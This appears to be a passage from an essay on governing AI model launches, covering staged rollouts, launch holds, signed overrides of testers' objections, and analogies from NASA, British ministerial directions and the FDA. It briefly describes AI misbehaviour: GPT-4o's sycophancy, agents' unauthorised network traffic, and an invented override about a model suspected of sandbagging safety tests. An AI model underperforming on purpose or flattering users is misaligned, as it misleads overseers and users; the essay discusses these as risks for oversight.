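A rollback also does little good until somebody notices the fault. Users spotted GPT-4o's flattery within a weekend, but a chatbot that gradually made people dependent on it might stay in use for months. Even a quick rollback cannot undo everything a hosted model has done. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems. If someone used it to steal data, OpenAI could not recover the data by withdrawing the model. For launches like these, H should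 stay high even though the company hosts the model.

A company that plans to publish weights can host the model first. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) recommends beta tests and other controlled access before an open-weight release, so that developers can see how people misuse the model and improve its safeguards while they still control it.

### Releasing to a few users first

In a staged rollout, a company gives a new version to a small share of its users and increases the share as long as no problem appears. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a system developed at Uber. In its example, a feature goes to 1% of users on the first day, then to 5%, 20%, 50% and, on the fifth day, 100%. Software compares these users with a control group and alerts the engineers if a chosen measure gets worse.

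Checking an ordinary statistical test every hour would produce too many false alarms, so Uber used a sequential test, which allows for repeated checks. When Zhao and colleagues artificially shifted one measure by about 5%, their system caught the change in at least 97% of trials, after 44 to 63 hours on average. It raised a false alarm in at most 4% of trials with no change. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes a similar testing method at Netflix.

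This is faster than most holds and doesn't require anyone to object. But Zhao and colleagues warn that a feature can be faulty even if no alert goes off, since there may be too little data to show the fault. A trial in a few cities can also miss a problem that affects people elsewhere. Most importantly for GPT-4o, the software monitors only the measures people chose. The sycophantic version did well in OpenAI's A/B test, so it would probably have reached everyone through a staged rollout based on the same measures.

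Rare harms are also hard to catch. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users and an update seriously harms one in 100,000 of them over a month. A release to 1% of users would harm about 50 people in that month, but fewer than two on the first day, and the average scores would hardly change. *From More to Better* (2026), a paper on experiments with digital products, accepts that rare but damaging failures may justify blocking a launch even when average quality improves. To find such failures, the company would need people to read complaints and conversations, in addition to tracking the scores.

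Some harms take time to develop, however many people use the product. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes what people learn by expanding a technology from what they learn by waiting, and notes that some side effects become visible only with time. It proposes a limit on how fast a technology can expand, which regulators adjust as evidence arrives. An AI company could adjust the pace of a staged rollout in the same way. If a tester fears that a chatbot will make lonely people dependent on it, two months with a small group would be more informative than two days with a large one.

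AI companies already stage some releases by choosing who gets access first. OpenAI initially gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because of recommendations from the US government, as McNeal (2026) reports in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. In September the company released Astra first to selected organisations and planned to give it to paying users "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

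Early access to a model that can find security flaws also gives defenders time to repair them. Mozilla used early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before any public release. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) calculate that the best head start for defenders in that case was about 168 days. Like the formula above, their calculation assumes that the loss from delay grows in proportion to its length. They could not observe that loss, so they tried a range of values and picked one from the middle of those for which a limited head start was best. The best head start also halves, to about 84 days, if their model includes one vulnerability instead of two. Their work is therefore better evidence for giving defenders a head start than for any particular number of days.

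### When the numbers are guesses

Nobody knows p when a tester first objects, but a standard hold of 4.6 days works reasonably well over a range of values. If p is only 4%, the company loses about 6 by holding the launch. If p is 20%, the hold brings a net gain of about 42, compared with 48 for the ideal length. A company could therefore start with a standard length for each type of launch and adjust it as its records grow.

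An objector who wants more time has reason to exaggerate the danger, and a product team that wants to launch has reason to exaggerate the cost of delay. Doubling the estimate of p or H lengthens a hold by only about three and a half days, but doubling c shortens it by the same amount, which cuts a 4.6-day hold to 1.1 days. Someone outside the product team should therefore estimate the cost of delay, preferably before anyone has objected.

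People can also disagree honestly. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume that developers are more optimistic about their products than the rest of society, and that a regulator cannot tell what developers really believe. They propose that the regulator decide whether a product needs a limited trial, then use the results to decide whether to allow a full release. A safety lead could treat a disputed launch the same way, without first settling whose estimate of p was right.

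Testers differ from one another too. Zhang and Esposito studied an AI agent that interviews job applicants, and found that two reviewers who scored the same batches of interviews differed by 0.79 standard deviations. When the stricter reviewer joined, the raw scores levelled off even though the agent was improving. An AI company could have several testers assess the same models to learn whether an objection came from an unusually strict tester.

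Competition can increase the loss from delay even if no one exaggerates it. If c rises from 4 to 10, the hold at p = 10% is no longer worth placing. After OpenAI slowed Astra's release in August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quoted Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, as saying that the length of such efforts would depend on market pressures (c in the formula) and on how hard it is to verify alignment (τ).

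A company has more control over τ. If extra researchers and computing power cut it from 5 to 2, the best hold shortens to 3.7 days and its net gain rises from about 12 to 27, before subtracting the cost of the extra resources. If checking is so slow that τ reaches 12.5, there should be no hold. Unquantified concerns are often the slowest to check, so this result weakens the case for holding a launch to investigate them. It also makes a limited release more attractive when the launch is reversible.

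Finally, the formula assumes that enough checking would eventually confirm any true concern. But researchers could miss a real fault if the tester guessed wrongly about its cause, because they would be looking for the wrong thing. If the planned checks could confirm only half of all true concerns, however long they ran, the best hold would fall to 1.1 days. If the company held the launch for 4.6 days anyway and found nothing, the chance that the tester was right would fall only from 10% to about 7%, so the decision owner would be wrong to treat the concern as settled.

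## What must a signed override say, and what happened when leaders signed one?

A hold can end with a doubt that nobody has confirmed or ruled out. Launching may well still be right, but under a reasoned override, whoever decides to launch must first write down their reasons and sign them. NASA, British ministers and the FDA have all gone ahead despite recorded objections, and in several cases we can now compare their reasons with what followed.

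### What goes into an override

The override begins with the objection, in words that the objector accepts. A manager who summarises an objection can easily soften it, as the Challenger managers did when they treated the O-ring warning as settled. If the manager and the objector cannot agree on the wording, the override should use the objector's own text.

The decision owner then sets out the evidence on both sides, including any checks that found nothing and what those checks could have missed. Next, the owner gives the reasons for launching now instead of after another week's work. Good test scores are not a sufficient reason if the objection is that the tests are unreliable.

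The decision owner also has to state what evidence would show the decision to be wrong, and it should be evidence the company could notice before anyone is badly hurt. Based on that, the override states who will monitor the model, what result will trigger a rollback, and when somebody will review the decision. One person signs the override before the launch.

A human should sign the override. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) found that senior staff still make the important go/no-go decisions at AI companies, but that the companies may soon begin delegating them to AI agents. An agent could draft an override, but it has no job or reputation to lose if the reasons turn out to be poor.

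Here is an invented override for the tester who suspects that a model is sandbagging:

> I will release Model B to all subscribers on 14 May. J. Osei has accepted this wording of the objection: "Model B may be deliberately underperforming in our safety tests. In 6 of 200 conversations it failed chemistry questions that it had answered correctly when I worded them as homework." The evidence for the objection is those six conversations, which a second tester reproduced. The evidence against it comes from five days in which researchers briefly trained Model B on similar questions. Its score rose by three points, about as much as the previous model's did, but this check would miss a model that also held back during training. I am launching because I put the chance that the objection is right at 5%, we host the model and can withdraw it within a day, and another week of the same check would add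 little. If Model B scores more than ten points above its official result when we disguise the test questions, that would show I was wrong. A. Lind's team will run disguised questions every day, and if the score crosses that line, Lind will restore Model A without asking me. R. Novak, who does not work on this product, will review my decision on 14 August. Signed: M. Duarte, head of product, 13 May, 10:40.

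Osei has accepted the description of the objection but not the decision. Lind can act without Duarte's permission because Duarte has signed and so now has a reason to hope that the bad result is a fluke.

### The shuttle flight that two officials opposed

In 2003, a 1.67-pound piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank destroyed the shuttle Columbia by making a hole in its wing. On the next mission, in July 2005, a one-pound piece broke off Discovery's tank. NASA removed the part that had shed it, but engineers still worried about 37 smaller foam structures called ice-frost ramps, which keep ice off the tank's metal brackets. They had found cracks under the ramps' thick foam. *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006) reports that computer models suggested pieces of up to 0.2 pounds could break away. A piece that size could cause catastrophic damage if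 it came off at the worst time and place.

Spaceflight Now reported that when NASA tested a new ramp in a wind tunnel, a large chunk of it blew off, while the old design shed only a little foam. NASA therefore had to choose between flying Discovery's next mission, STS-121, with the old ramps and waiting for a better design.

NASA's engineers rated the ramps "probable/catastrophic", meaning they would probably cause a disaster if the shuttle flew about 100 more times with them. No shuttle had ever flown with a risk formally in this unacceptable class. Wayne Hale, the shuttle programme manager, had helped to put the ramps in that class. He said his main aim was to get the issue to a high enough level, as Harwood reported in a separate article.

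The dispute reached NASA's leadership at a two-day review in June 2006. Every member of the review board voted to fly except Chris Scolese, the chief engineer, and Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety. Both men signed the certificate of flight readiness but crossed out the words "I concur with proceeding with this mission", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*. Scolese wrote that he remained "no go" because the shuttle might be lost, but that he would not appeal because the crew could take refuge on the International Space Station. O'Connor wrote something similar. He had voted no partly to make sure the decision went to NASA's Administrator, Michael Griffin, who was in the room and formally accepted the risk there.

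Bergin reports in *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* that a safety panel at the Marshall Space Flight Center and a group of propulsion engineers from three NASA centres also considered the risk unacceptable.

Griffin gave his reasons to the press the same day, as recorded in SpaceRef's *NASA STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing (Transcript)* (2006). He said the ramps had never destroyed a shuttle in 114 flights. The models predicted worse damage than the flights had shown, so he argued that engineers did not yet understand the foam well enough to be sure a new design would be better, and that flying would give them data. Waiting would also push too many space station flights into the last years before the shuttle's retirement in 2010.

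Those were reasons for risking the shuttle. Griffin accepted the risk to the crew because they could take refuge on the space station. Falling foam could not stop Discovery from reaching orbit, and the astronauts could then inspect the damage. If the shuttle was unsafe to land, they could wait on the station for another shuttle, Atlantis. Managers would call for the rescue by the tenth day of the flight, and Atlantis could launch on 21 August, 51 days after Discovery's planned launch. The station could support everyone for about 82 days. Griffin admitted that without this refuge he would have had to think harder about putting a crew on board.

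This was an unusually good override because the objectors chose their own words and a named person gave reasons that answered their objections. Its main gap was that Atlantis, the rescue shuttle, would have flown with the same ramps. O'Connor agreed that launching Atlantis would be a hard decision if the ramps had crippled Discovery, although he expected everyone to work harder on the problem because people needed rescuing.

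### Did the safe flight prove Griffin right?

Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely on 17 July. The safe landing alone is very weak evidence about whether the objectors were right. Suppose "probable" meant an even chance of losing a shuttle over 100 flights. The risk on each flight would be about 0.7%, so more than 99 flights in 100 would return safely even if the objectors were right. Griffin's record of 114 flights without a loss would occur about 45% of the time. The risk over the 16 remaining flights would be about 10%, which supports Griffin's statement that he did not expect to see the event in that time. He and his objectors could have agreed on all these figures and still disagreed about whether to fly.

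The condition of the tank is more informative. Marshall's engineers had predicted four foam losses from the ramps on this flight. NASASpaceflight's *Images of tank show little damage* (2006) reported that photographs showed the modified ramps intact. In August 2006 NASA reported that some foam beside a ramp had come off, but more than 135 seconds into the flight, when the air is too thin for debris to hit the shuttle hard. Inspectors counted 96 hits on Discovery's underside, down from 152 after the previous flight, according to Space.com's *NASA: Fewer Heat Shield Dings on Shuttle Discovery*. These results are modest evidence against the engineers' prediction.

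NASA also noted that the lost foam weighed less than the 0.25 pounds it allowed for that area. But the Marshall safety panel had complained before the flight that NASA based such allowances on what the manufacturing process could achieve rather than on what the shuttle could survive. The panel believed the safe limit for the ramps might be about a twentieth of the official one. Anyone checking an override should therefore judge the outcome by the objector's standard as well as the decision owner's.

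The flight did not test the reason Griffin relied on most. Discovery was not badly damaged, so the crew never needed the station, and Griffin never had to decide whether to launch Atlantis with the same ramps. His argument was strong because it did not depend on the foam staying on, so the safe landing adds little support for it.

Griffin's override had no expiry date, a fault that became visible only later. Managers had accepted the old ramps for a few flights, and the Los Angeles Times reported that they planned to fix them two or three missions later. NASA's *Space Shuttle External Tank ET-128, STS-124* dates the first interim changes to the ramps on the hydrogen tank to late 2007, on the sixth flight counting from STS-121. The full redesign flew on the ninth, in 2008. Every flight had its own readiness review, so managers had chances to reconsider. But if Griffin's acceptance had expired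 after the third flight, somebody would have had to sign again and explain the delay.

### British ministerial directions

The most senior civil servant in a British government department is usually also its accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for how the department spends money. HM Treasury (2023) sets four tests for a spending proposal:

- Regularity: it has a legal basis and the necessary approval from Parliament and the Treasury, and it fits the budget.
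- Propriety: it meets high standards of public conduct and Parliament's rules for controlling spending.
- Value for money: it is worth more to the public finances as a whole than the alternatives, including doing nothing.
- Feasibility: the department can carry it out accurately, sustainably and on time.

If a minister wants to go ahead with a proposal that fails a test, the accounting officer should ask for a written instruction, called a ministerial direction. Once the minister gives it, the accounting officer must carry out the policy, but the minister is accountable for the decision to spend the money. The spending is held until the minister signs, so the minister cannot override the officer by not replying.

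Since 2011 the government's default has been to publish directions, according to its own list, *Ministerial Directions*. If a direction has to stay confidential, the accounting officer shows it to the chairs of two parliamentary committees, explains why it is confidential and says when it is likely to be published, according to a Treasury answer on Parallel Parliament. But in March 2026 the Treasury declined to tell an MP whether ministers had issued any confidential directions since July 2024, so outsiders cannot check that the public list is complete (Parallel Parliament, *Ministerial Powers*, 2026).

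The published numbers are small, with one exception:

| Period | Directions |
|---|---|
| Coalition government, 2010–2015 | 3 |
| May 2015 to October 2016 | 7 |
| 2018 | 7 |
| 2019 | 5 |
| 2020 | 19 |

The first two counts come from Civil Service World's *Garden Bridge ministerial direction caused "frustration" at centre of government*, and the others from the same outlet's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds* (2021). The Institute for Government (2021), a think tank, called the 2020 figure the highest ever, compared with an average of fewer than three a year over the previous decade. Most of the 2020 directions were for emergency pandemic support to businesses, so the rise reflects how fast ministers had to spend and does not show that they had become more reckless.

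Low numbers are harder to interpret. They could mean that ministers drop plans after a private warning, which leaves no direction to count. The Institute for Government does report that ministers normally choose another option when officials warn them. But the National Audit Office's *Accountability to Parliament for taxpayers' money* (2016) found that officials were not using directions effectively. Nobody had asked for one over the NHS's national IT programme, for example, despite clear concerns about its value. Officials also believed that standing up to ministers would damage their careers. The auditors accepted that the threat of a direction could prevent bad decisions, but said there was no way of knowing how systematically this happened.

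The Garden Bridge, a proposed footbridge across the Thames in London, comes closest to a documented case of a request for a direction changing a plan. In May 2016 Philip Rutnam, the senior official at the Department for Transport, asked for a direction before guaranteeing up to £15 million of cancellation costs for the charity behind the bridge, because he thought the guarantee exposed taxpayers to too much of the risk of failure. The head of the civil service emailed him to say that the prime minister and the chancellor were frustrated that he needed one. The transport secretary gave the direction. In August a new transport secretary extended the guarantee but cut the cap to £9 million. Civil Service World does not link the cut to Rutnam's objection, so the case is at best weak evidence that his request changed the plan. The charity abandoned the bridge in 2017, after spending about £43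 million of public money.

Officials can also use a direction to record that they do not know whether a plan meets the required tests. In 2025 the government rushed through a law to take control of a steelworks whose blast furnaces were at risk of closing. Gareth Davies, the business department's accounting officer, agreed with the plan but asked the business secretary for a direction in his letter *British Steel*, because there was no time to gather evidence. He found that the plan met the tests of regularity and propriety. He did not find that it met those of feasibility or value for money, but he was not calling it unfeasible or poor value. This is a useful model for an AI company because it lets someone record an unquantified concern without exaggerating it. The argument for haste is weaker for an AI launch, which can usually wait, than for a blast furnace, which may never restart once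 it cools.

In April 2022 the senior official at the Home Office wrote a similar letter about the policy of sending asylum seekers to Rwanda, saying there was not enough evidence that it would deter people from crossing the Channel in small boats. The home secretary directed him to proceed. The next government cancelled the scheme in July 2024 and put its cost at £700 million. Four people had gone to Rwanda, all volunteers. Taxpayers clearly got poor value, but the scheme never properly started, so nobody found out whether it would have deterred anyone.

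A direction can also prevent the scrutiny it should prompt. Peter Riddell, then head of the Institute for Government, told Civil Service World that an official wants the direction as protection when a parliamentary committee asks questions. The Better Government Initiative's *One Man Two Governors* complains that the main spending committee is reluctant to investigate once an official has a direction. An AI company could make the same mistake if it stopped questioning a decision once a leader had signed an override. A review date on every override would help prevent this.

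### Two approvals at the FDA

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a genetic disease, mainly of boys, in which the muscles waste away because they lack a protein called dystrophin. The FDA can grant accelerated approval to a drug for such a disease if the drug changes a biological measure reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit.

In 2016 Sarepta Therapeutics sought accelerated approval for eteplirsen. The drug's main clinical study had only 12 boys. In a later study, average dystrophin in muscle samples from 12 patients rose from 0.16% to 0.44% of the normal level over 48 weeks. FDA reviewers thought this was too little to predict a benefit, and outside advisers voted seven to six against accelerated approval.

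Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, overruled the reviewers in a signed memo that July. She argued that even small amounts of dystrophin were reasonably likely to help and that the law allowed flexibility for a disease this serious. Ellis Unger, whose office had handled the application, appealed. He called the drug a "scientifically elegant placebo" that would give families false hope. Luciana Borio, the acting chief scientist, led a review of the dispute and shared many of Unger's doubts. The commissioner, Robert Califf, deferred to Woodcock in his own memo. The FDA approved eteplirsen in September and made the dispute public.

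Unger had objected that nobody had shown the drug to work. The confirmatory trial should have settled this, but it was unfinished when the FDA's 2021 deadline for results passed, and the FDA did not withdraw the drug. In November 2025 Sarepta reported that a trial of two closely related drugs had missed its main goal. That result gives Unger's doubts some support, though the trial did not test eteplirsen itself. Woodcock's override had written reasons, a signature and a review date, but no consequence attached if that date passed without an answer.

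The second case was Elevidys, a gene therapy from the same company. The FDA first approved it in 2023, for children aged four and five. That autumn a trial of 125 boys aged four to seven missed its main goal. Treated boys scored 0.65 points higher than untreated boys on a 34-point movement scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They did better on some secondary measures, such as how quickly they stood up.

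In June 2024 Peter Marks, who ran the FDA centre responsible for gene therapies, relied on those secondary measures to extend the approval to patients aged four and over who could walk. He also gave accelerated approval for those who could not. He signed a memo overruling the reviewers and two senior officials, Nicole Verdun and Lola Fashoyin-Aje. Their main objection was again that Sarepta had not shown that the treatment worked.

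In March 2025 Sarepta disclosed that a 16-year-old had died of acute liver failure after receiving Elevidys, and in June the death of a 15-year-old. Neither patient could walk, and Sarepta stopped supplying the treatment for patients who couldn't. In July news emerged of a third death, in a trial of a different Sarepta therapy that used the same virus to deliver its gene. The FDA then asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta refused at first, then agreed. A week later the FDA let it resume supplies for patients who could walk. In November 2025 the FDA formally limited Elevidys to those patients and added its most serious type of warning, about liver failure.

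The reviewers and Marks both knew that liver injury was a risk, but it was not central to the reviewers' case, so it would be wrong to say they had predicted these deaths. Nor do the deaths show that Elevidys fails to help muscles. They bear on the reviewers' argument because a serious risk may be worth taking for a real benefit, and the reviewers had said that nobody had established one. The evidence was thinnest for patients who could not walk, the group in which both deaths occurred. Marks's decision for that group looks worse than it did in 2024, mainly because the known risk proved more serious and partly because of what the reviewers had argued.

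Marks left the FDA in the spring of 2025 after a dispute over vaccines, so he was no longer there when the agency reversed part of his decision. His successors and the public could still read his reasons for it.

### How to check an override later

A look-back review checks whether the reasons in an override held up. People who know how a decision turned out find this hard to judge fairly. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked people to rate decisions such as a surgeon's choice to operate. Participants rated the same choice more highly when the patient had lived, even though the surgeon had known the same facts in either case.

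A company can reduce this bias by having the reviewer grade the override before learning the outcome. The reviewer could use questions that Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest: did the decision owner disclose the evidence, state the uncertainty, answer the warning in writing and refrain from retaliating against the critic? They would defend a reasonable decision that turned out badly. Otherwise, they argue, decision owners will behave like surgeons who keep their death rates down by refusing the sickest patients.

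Outcomes are more useful when a company has many overrides. Suppose a decision owner signs 20 and in each one estimates a 5% chance that the objector is right. If those estimates are good and the cases are independent, there is about a 36% chance that none of the objections will prove right, and about an 8% chance that three or more will. If three did, the company would have a good reason to ask whether this person takes objections too lightly. It can do this calculation only if each override includes a probability, even a rough one.

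An auditor also has to check that the log is complete. The simplest way is to compare the company's lists of launches and recorded objections, and look for an override wherever an objection was still open on launch day. Timestamps show whether the decision owner signed before or after the launch. The auditor should ask the objectors whether they had accepted the wording, and how their careers have gone since. Examining a few withdrawn objections also helps, because a manager can avoid signing an override by wearing the objector down.

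The Northern Ireland Department of Finance's *Ministerial directions*, a single public list of every direction since 2007, is a simple model for the log. An AI company would have to keep some details private. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose publishing a summary of each decision, including who owned it, whether anyone challenged it and what happened. An independent supervisor would see the full record, including the challengers' names, so that a junior employee could object without being punished.

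Their proposal extends beyond launches. They want a named person attached to every consequential decision, including earlier ones such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. In the OpenAI incident of 2026, they note, engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July. A launch override would have come too late to record that judgement. However, logging every consequential decision takes much more work, and staff may start filling in the log without thinking.

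Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that their own proposal could fail. "If the record can change nothing, the name is decoration," they write. They also warn that a company might log the challenge after the decision, so that the record shows dissent that could never have changed anything. The eteplirsen case closely fits the first warning. The FDA kept an excellent record of the dispute, but the trial deadline then passed without consequence. The proposal has not been tested in an AI company. Its support comes from theory and fifty analogies, and three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review.

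### Will people write less if a court might read it?

The main objection to written overrides comes from lawyers. If a launch goes wrong, injured users or a state may sue, and the company may have to hand over a document showing that an employee warned of the danger and a named executive went ahead. A careful lawyer might therefore advise everyone to discuss the matter by phone instead of in writing.

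This fear is realistic. When Massachusetts sued Meta, which owns Instagram, over harm to young people, its complaint quoted an internal dispute about filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. According to the complaint, executives had backed a ban, but in 2020 Mark Zuckerberg rejected it, saying he had seen no data showing that the filters did harm. Margaret Gould Stewart, a vice-president, replied that she would respect his decision but wanted to say "for the record" that she thought it was wrong. The state used the unquantified concern, the override and the written dissent against the company. Meta has said that the states suing it quote its documents selectively.

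Careful reasoning may not win a company much sympathy either. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist Kip Viscusi gave nearly 500 people eligible for jury service cases in which a carmaker had left a known fault in place. They tended to punish the company more if it had first weighed the cost of a repair against the lives it would save. An override contains this sort of weighing, so a decision owner has some reason to fear that a jury will mistake it for callousness.

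But staying silent carries legal risks too. After contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people, a shareholder sued the directors for failing to oversee food safety. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let the case go ahead, partly because the board's minutes showed no regular discussion of the subject. In 2021 a court allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX crashes, which settled for $237.5 million. The lack of a record helped the plaintiffs in both cases. But both were shareholder claims against directors, and a good override would help less against an injured user, who can argue that the company understood the danger and launched anyway.

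Telling staff not to write things down can also backfire. In 2024 the judge in the US government's antitrust case against Google wrote that he was "taken aback" by how far the company went to avoid leaving a paper trail. In a separate case brought by Epic Games, another judge had told jurors they could assume the chats Google failed to keep would have hurt its defence.

A company without overrides still has documents. Stewart's reply was an ordinary message, and testers will keep writing to one another about models that worry them. A lawsuit can uncover those messages whether or not the decision owner ever answered them. With an override, the company could at least show what it checked, why it went ahead and what safeguards it put in place. That helps only if the reasons are decent, which gives anyone about to launch over an objection a fair incentive to make sure they are.

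The personal risk to whoever signs is a more serious difficulty. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that if this risk is too great, people will choose whatever decision is easiest to defend. In an AI company, that might mean delaying every launch that drew an objection, which would make each objection almost a veto. The company can make such delays less likely by promising to defend and insure anyone who signs an honest override, even if it turns out badly, and by punishing only people who hide evidence or ignore an objection.

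US law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, and a 2005 law protects certain reports that hospitals make to learn from their mistakes. Legislators could give look-back reviews similar protection, so that AI companies could investigate their overrides candidly. The override itself should stay open to the courts, because a decision owner who knew that no outsider could ever read it would have much less reason to take care over it.

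## Does having to give reasons improve a decision?

A signed override helps people judge a launch decision afterwards. It might also improve the decision, if someone who expects to justify a launch thinks about it more carefully. Psychologists call this expectation "accountability" and have run experiments on it since the 1970s.

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a research review, concludes that only some kinds of accountability make people think harder and more self-critically. Accountability works best when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to justify themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, values accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares more about how people decided than about the result.

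Many launch decisions do not meet these conditions. The decision owner often knows that the chief executive wants to launch, may have promised a date before anyone objected, and expects colleagues to judge the decision by how well the product does.

### Reasons written before and after taking a position

The clearest evidence on timing comes from *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989). The researchers asked 325 people about affirmative action, university tuition fees, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. Some participants answered anonymously. The rest expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. The experimenters described this person as liberal or conservative, or said nothing about the person's views.

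Some participants wrote down their private thoughts on each issue before marking their position on a scale, and others marked their position first. Two scorers then rated the complexity of the thoughts from 1 to 7. Someone who simply called the death penalty barbaric scored 1, while someone who thought some crimes deserved it but worried about executing an innocent person scored 3.

| Whom participants expected to answer to | Average score, thoughts written first | Average score, position taken first |
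|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone whose views they did not know | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

If every score had been either 1 or 3, an average of 2.05 would mean that about 53% of answers recognised a second side to the issue, compared with 28% of answers from anonymous participants. Among people who took a position first, having to face a stranger with unknown views would cut the share from 32% to 20%.

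The worrying result for a launch decision came from the participants who took a position first. They knew from the start that they would have to justify themselves, but after committing to a view, they mostly wrote down reasons they were right. Anonymous participants did not show this effect, so neither taking a position nor expecting to explain it was enough on its own to narrow people's thinking.

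Writing first had a drawback too, because participants shifted towards the views of the person they expected to meet. On a scale where 7 was the most liberal, those who wrote first averaged 4.8 if they were anonymous, 5.5 if they expected to meet a liberal and 4.4 if they expected a conservative. People who had taken a position before writing hardly moved. Tetlock and colleagues think the others imagined the listener's point of view while writing and partly adopted it. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock described "elastic-band shifts", in which people move towards an audience's views and return to their own once it has gone.

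A decision owner who writes to a chief executive known to want the launch may write early, think hard and still reach the view the chief executive already held. Sluga's *Hour of Judgment*, a dissertation on accountability, suggests that limiting the information that passes between the two sides can help. In an AI company, the chief executive could stay silent about a disputed launch until the decision owner had written out the arguments.

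M. Duarte signed the invented override in the previous section at 10:40 on the day before the launch. Duarte therefore wrote the reasons before launching, but could have decided a week earlier. A company that wants the writing to affect the decision needs an earlier document. Soon after a tester objects, the decision owner could write the case for launching and the case for waiting, estimate the chance that the objection is right, and list the findings that would change the decision. The owner would decide and sign only after a reader who has expressed no view on the launch had replied. Ideally the company would not yet have announced a launch date, because announcing one would give it a public promise to defend.

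Reasons written after a decision are weaker evidence of what persuaded the decision-maker, though they can still be true and a reviewer can check them. Michael Griffin, for example, explained the 2006 shuttle launch to reporters after he had accepted the risk.

### Answering for the method or for the result

Once a product is out, its owner may be reluctant to admit that launching it was a mistake. In the classic study *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, Staw (1976) found that people put more money into a failing course of action when they were personally responsible for choosing it, a tendency known as escalation of commitment.

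In 1992, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw tested ways to reduce people's tendency to keep putting money into a losing choice. People who expected to explain how they had made their decision put in less additional money, while those who expected others to judge them by the result tended to put in more. The finding became a standard argument for judging people on their method (process accountability) rather than their results (outcome accountability).

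The finding has not held up well. In *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment, keeping the materials and procedure as close to the original as they could, and found no effect from either kind of accountability. They tried again with more participants and a stronger form of accountability, and again found no effect. Three of the same researchers then tested another bias in *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse* (Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt, 2023). In two experiments, neither kind of accountability reduced people's tendency to give losses more weight than gains.

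Staw's original result is also in some doubt. Białek and colleagues tested 365 people in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021) and found no escalation; participants invested more in the more promising projects. But *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a study with methods set in advance, partly supported Staw's result. Escalation may well be real in some settings, but a company should not count on a written explanation to stop it.

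It could instead give the later decision to someone else. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions for the Management*, tested this in a working organisation because the advice had come mainly from studies of students. They found conditional support for making different people responsible for the first decision and later ones. In the invented override, A. Lind can restore the old model without asking Duarte, so the reversal doesn't depend on Duarte's ability to admit mistakes.

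Judging people on their method also suits some tasks better than others. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) describes one study in which it led people to give more accurate probabilities, which would be useful in an override that estimates the chance that an objector is right. In another study, people judged on results did better at tasks that required them to take in a whole pattern at once. A tester's sense that a chatbot is "off" may be closer to the second kind of task. If so, asking the tester to defend each step of their reasoning could make the judgement worse.

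### From the laboratory to a launch

Tetlock's participants spent a few minutes on each issue and risked an awkward conversation with a stranger, while an executive might spend weeks on a launch and risk a bonus, a promotion or the company's position against a rival. The pressures found in the experiments probably exist in a launch meeting too, but we can't infer how strong they are when so much money depends on the answer. The experiments also mostly measured how people thought. Tetlock and colleagues scored the complexity of an argument, and a complex argument can still lead to a bad launch.

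In a business simulation that tried to imitate an executive's position (Fox and Staw, 1979), people were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board. If real executives behave the same way, threatening to sack anyone whose override turns out badly may make them defend the launch more stubbornly and delay rolling it back.

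Patil and colleagues doubt that the benefits of process accountability will carry over to real organisations. In most experiments, participants did not know what their audience would consider a good method, so they had to think of something that would satisfy almost anyone. Employees usually do know, so they can follow the approved steps and use the approved phrases, much as companies give stock explanations when a rule lets them either comply or explain why they haven't. An override form with a box for every required consideration might therefore encourage less thought than an open-ended explanation written for a well-informed reader whose views the writer doesn't know.

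The tone of the request may matter too. In many of these studies, people judged on their method were interviewed about how they reached their decision, while some of those judged on results got only a bonus for being right. Patil and colleagues suspect that the interview made people feel respected, which could account for some of the benefit. They contrast "justify/defend your views" with "help us to understand why you see things as you do". A company can easily adopt the second wording, although nobody has shown how much difference it would make to a launch.

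Sluga is less troubled by the differences between laboratory and office, because an organisation can copy an unusual form of accountability that works in an experiment, even if no organisation currently does anything similar. That argument is fair for when reasons are given and who reads them, since a company controls both, but a company cannot so easily hide that everybody wants the product to ship.

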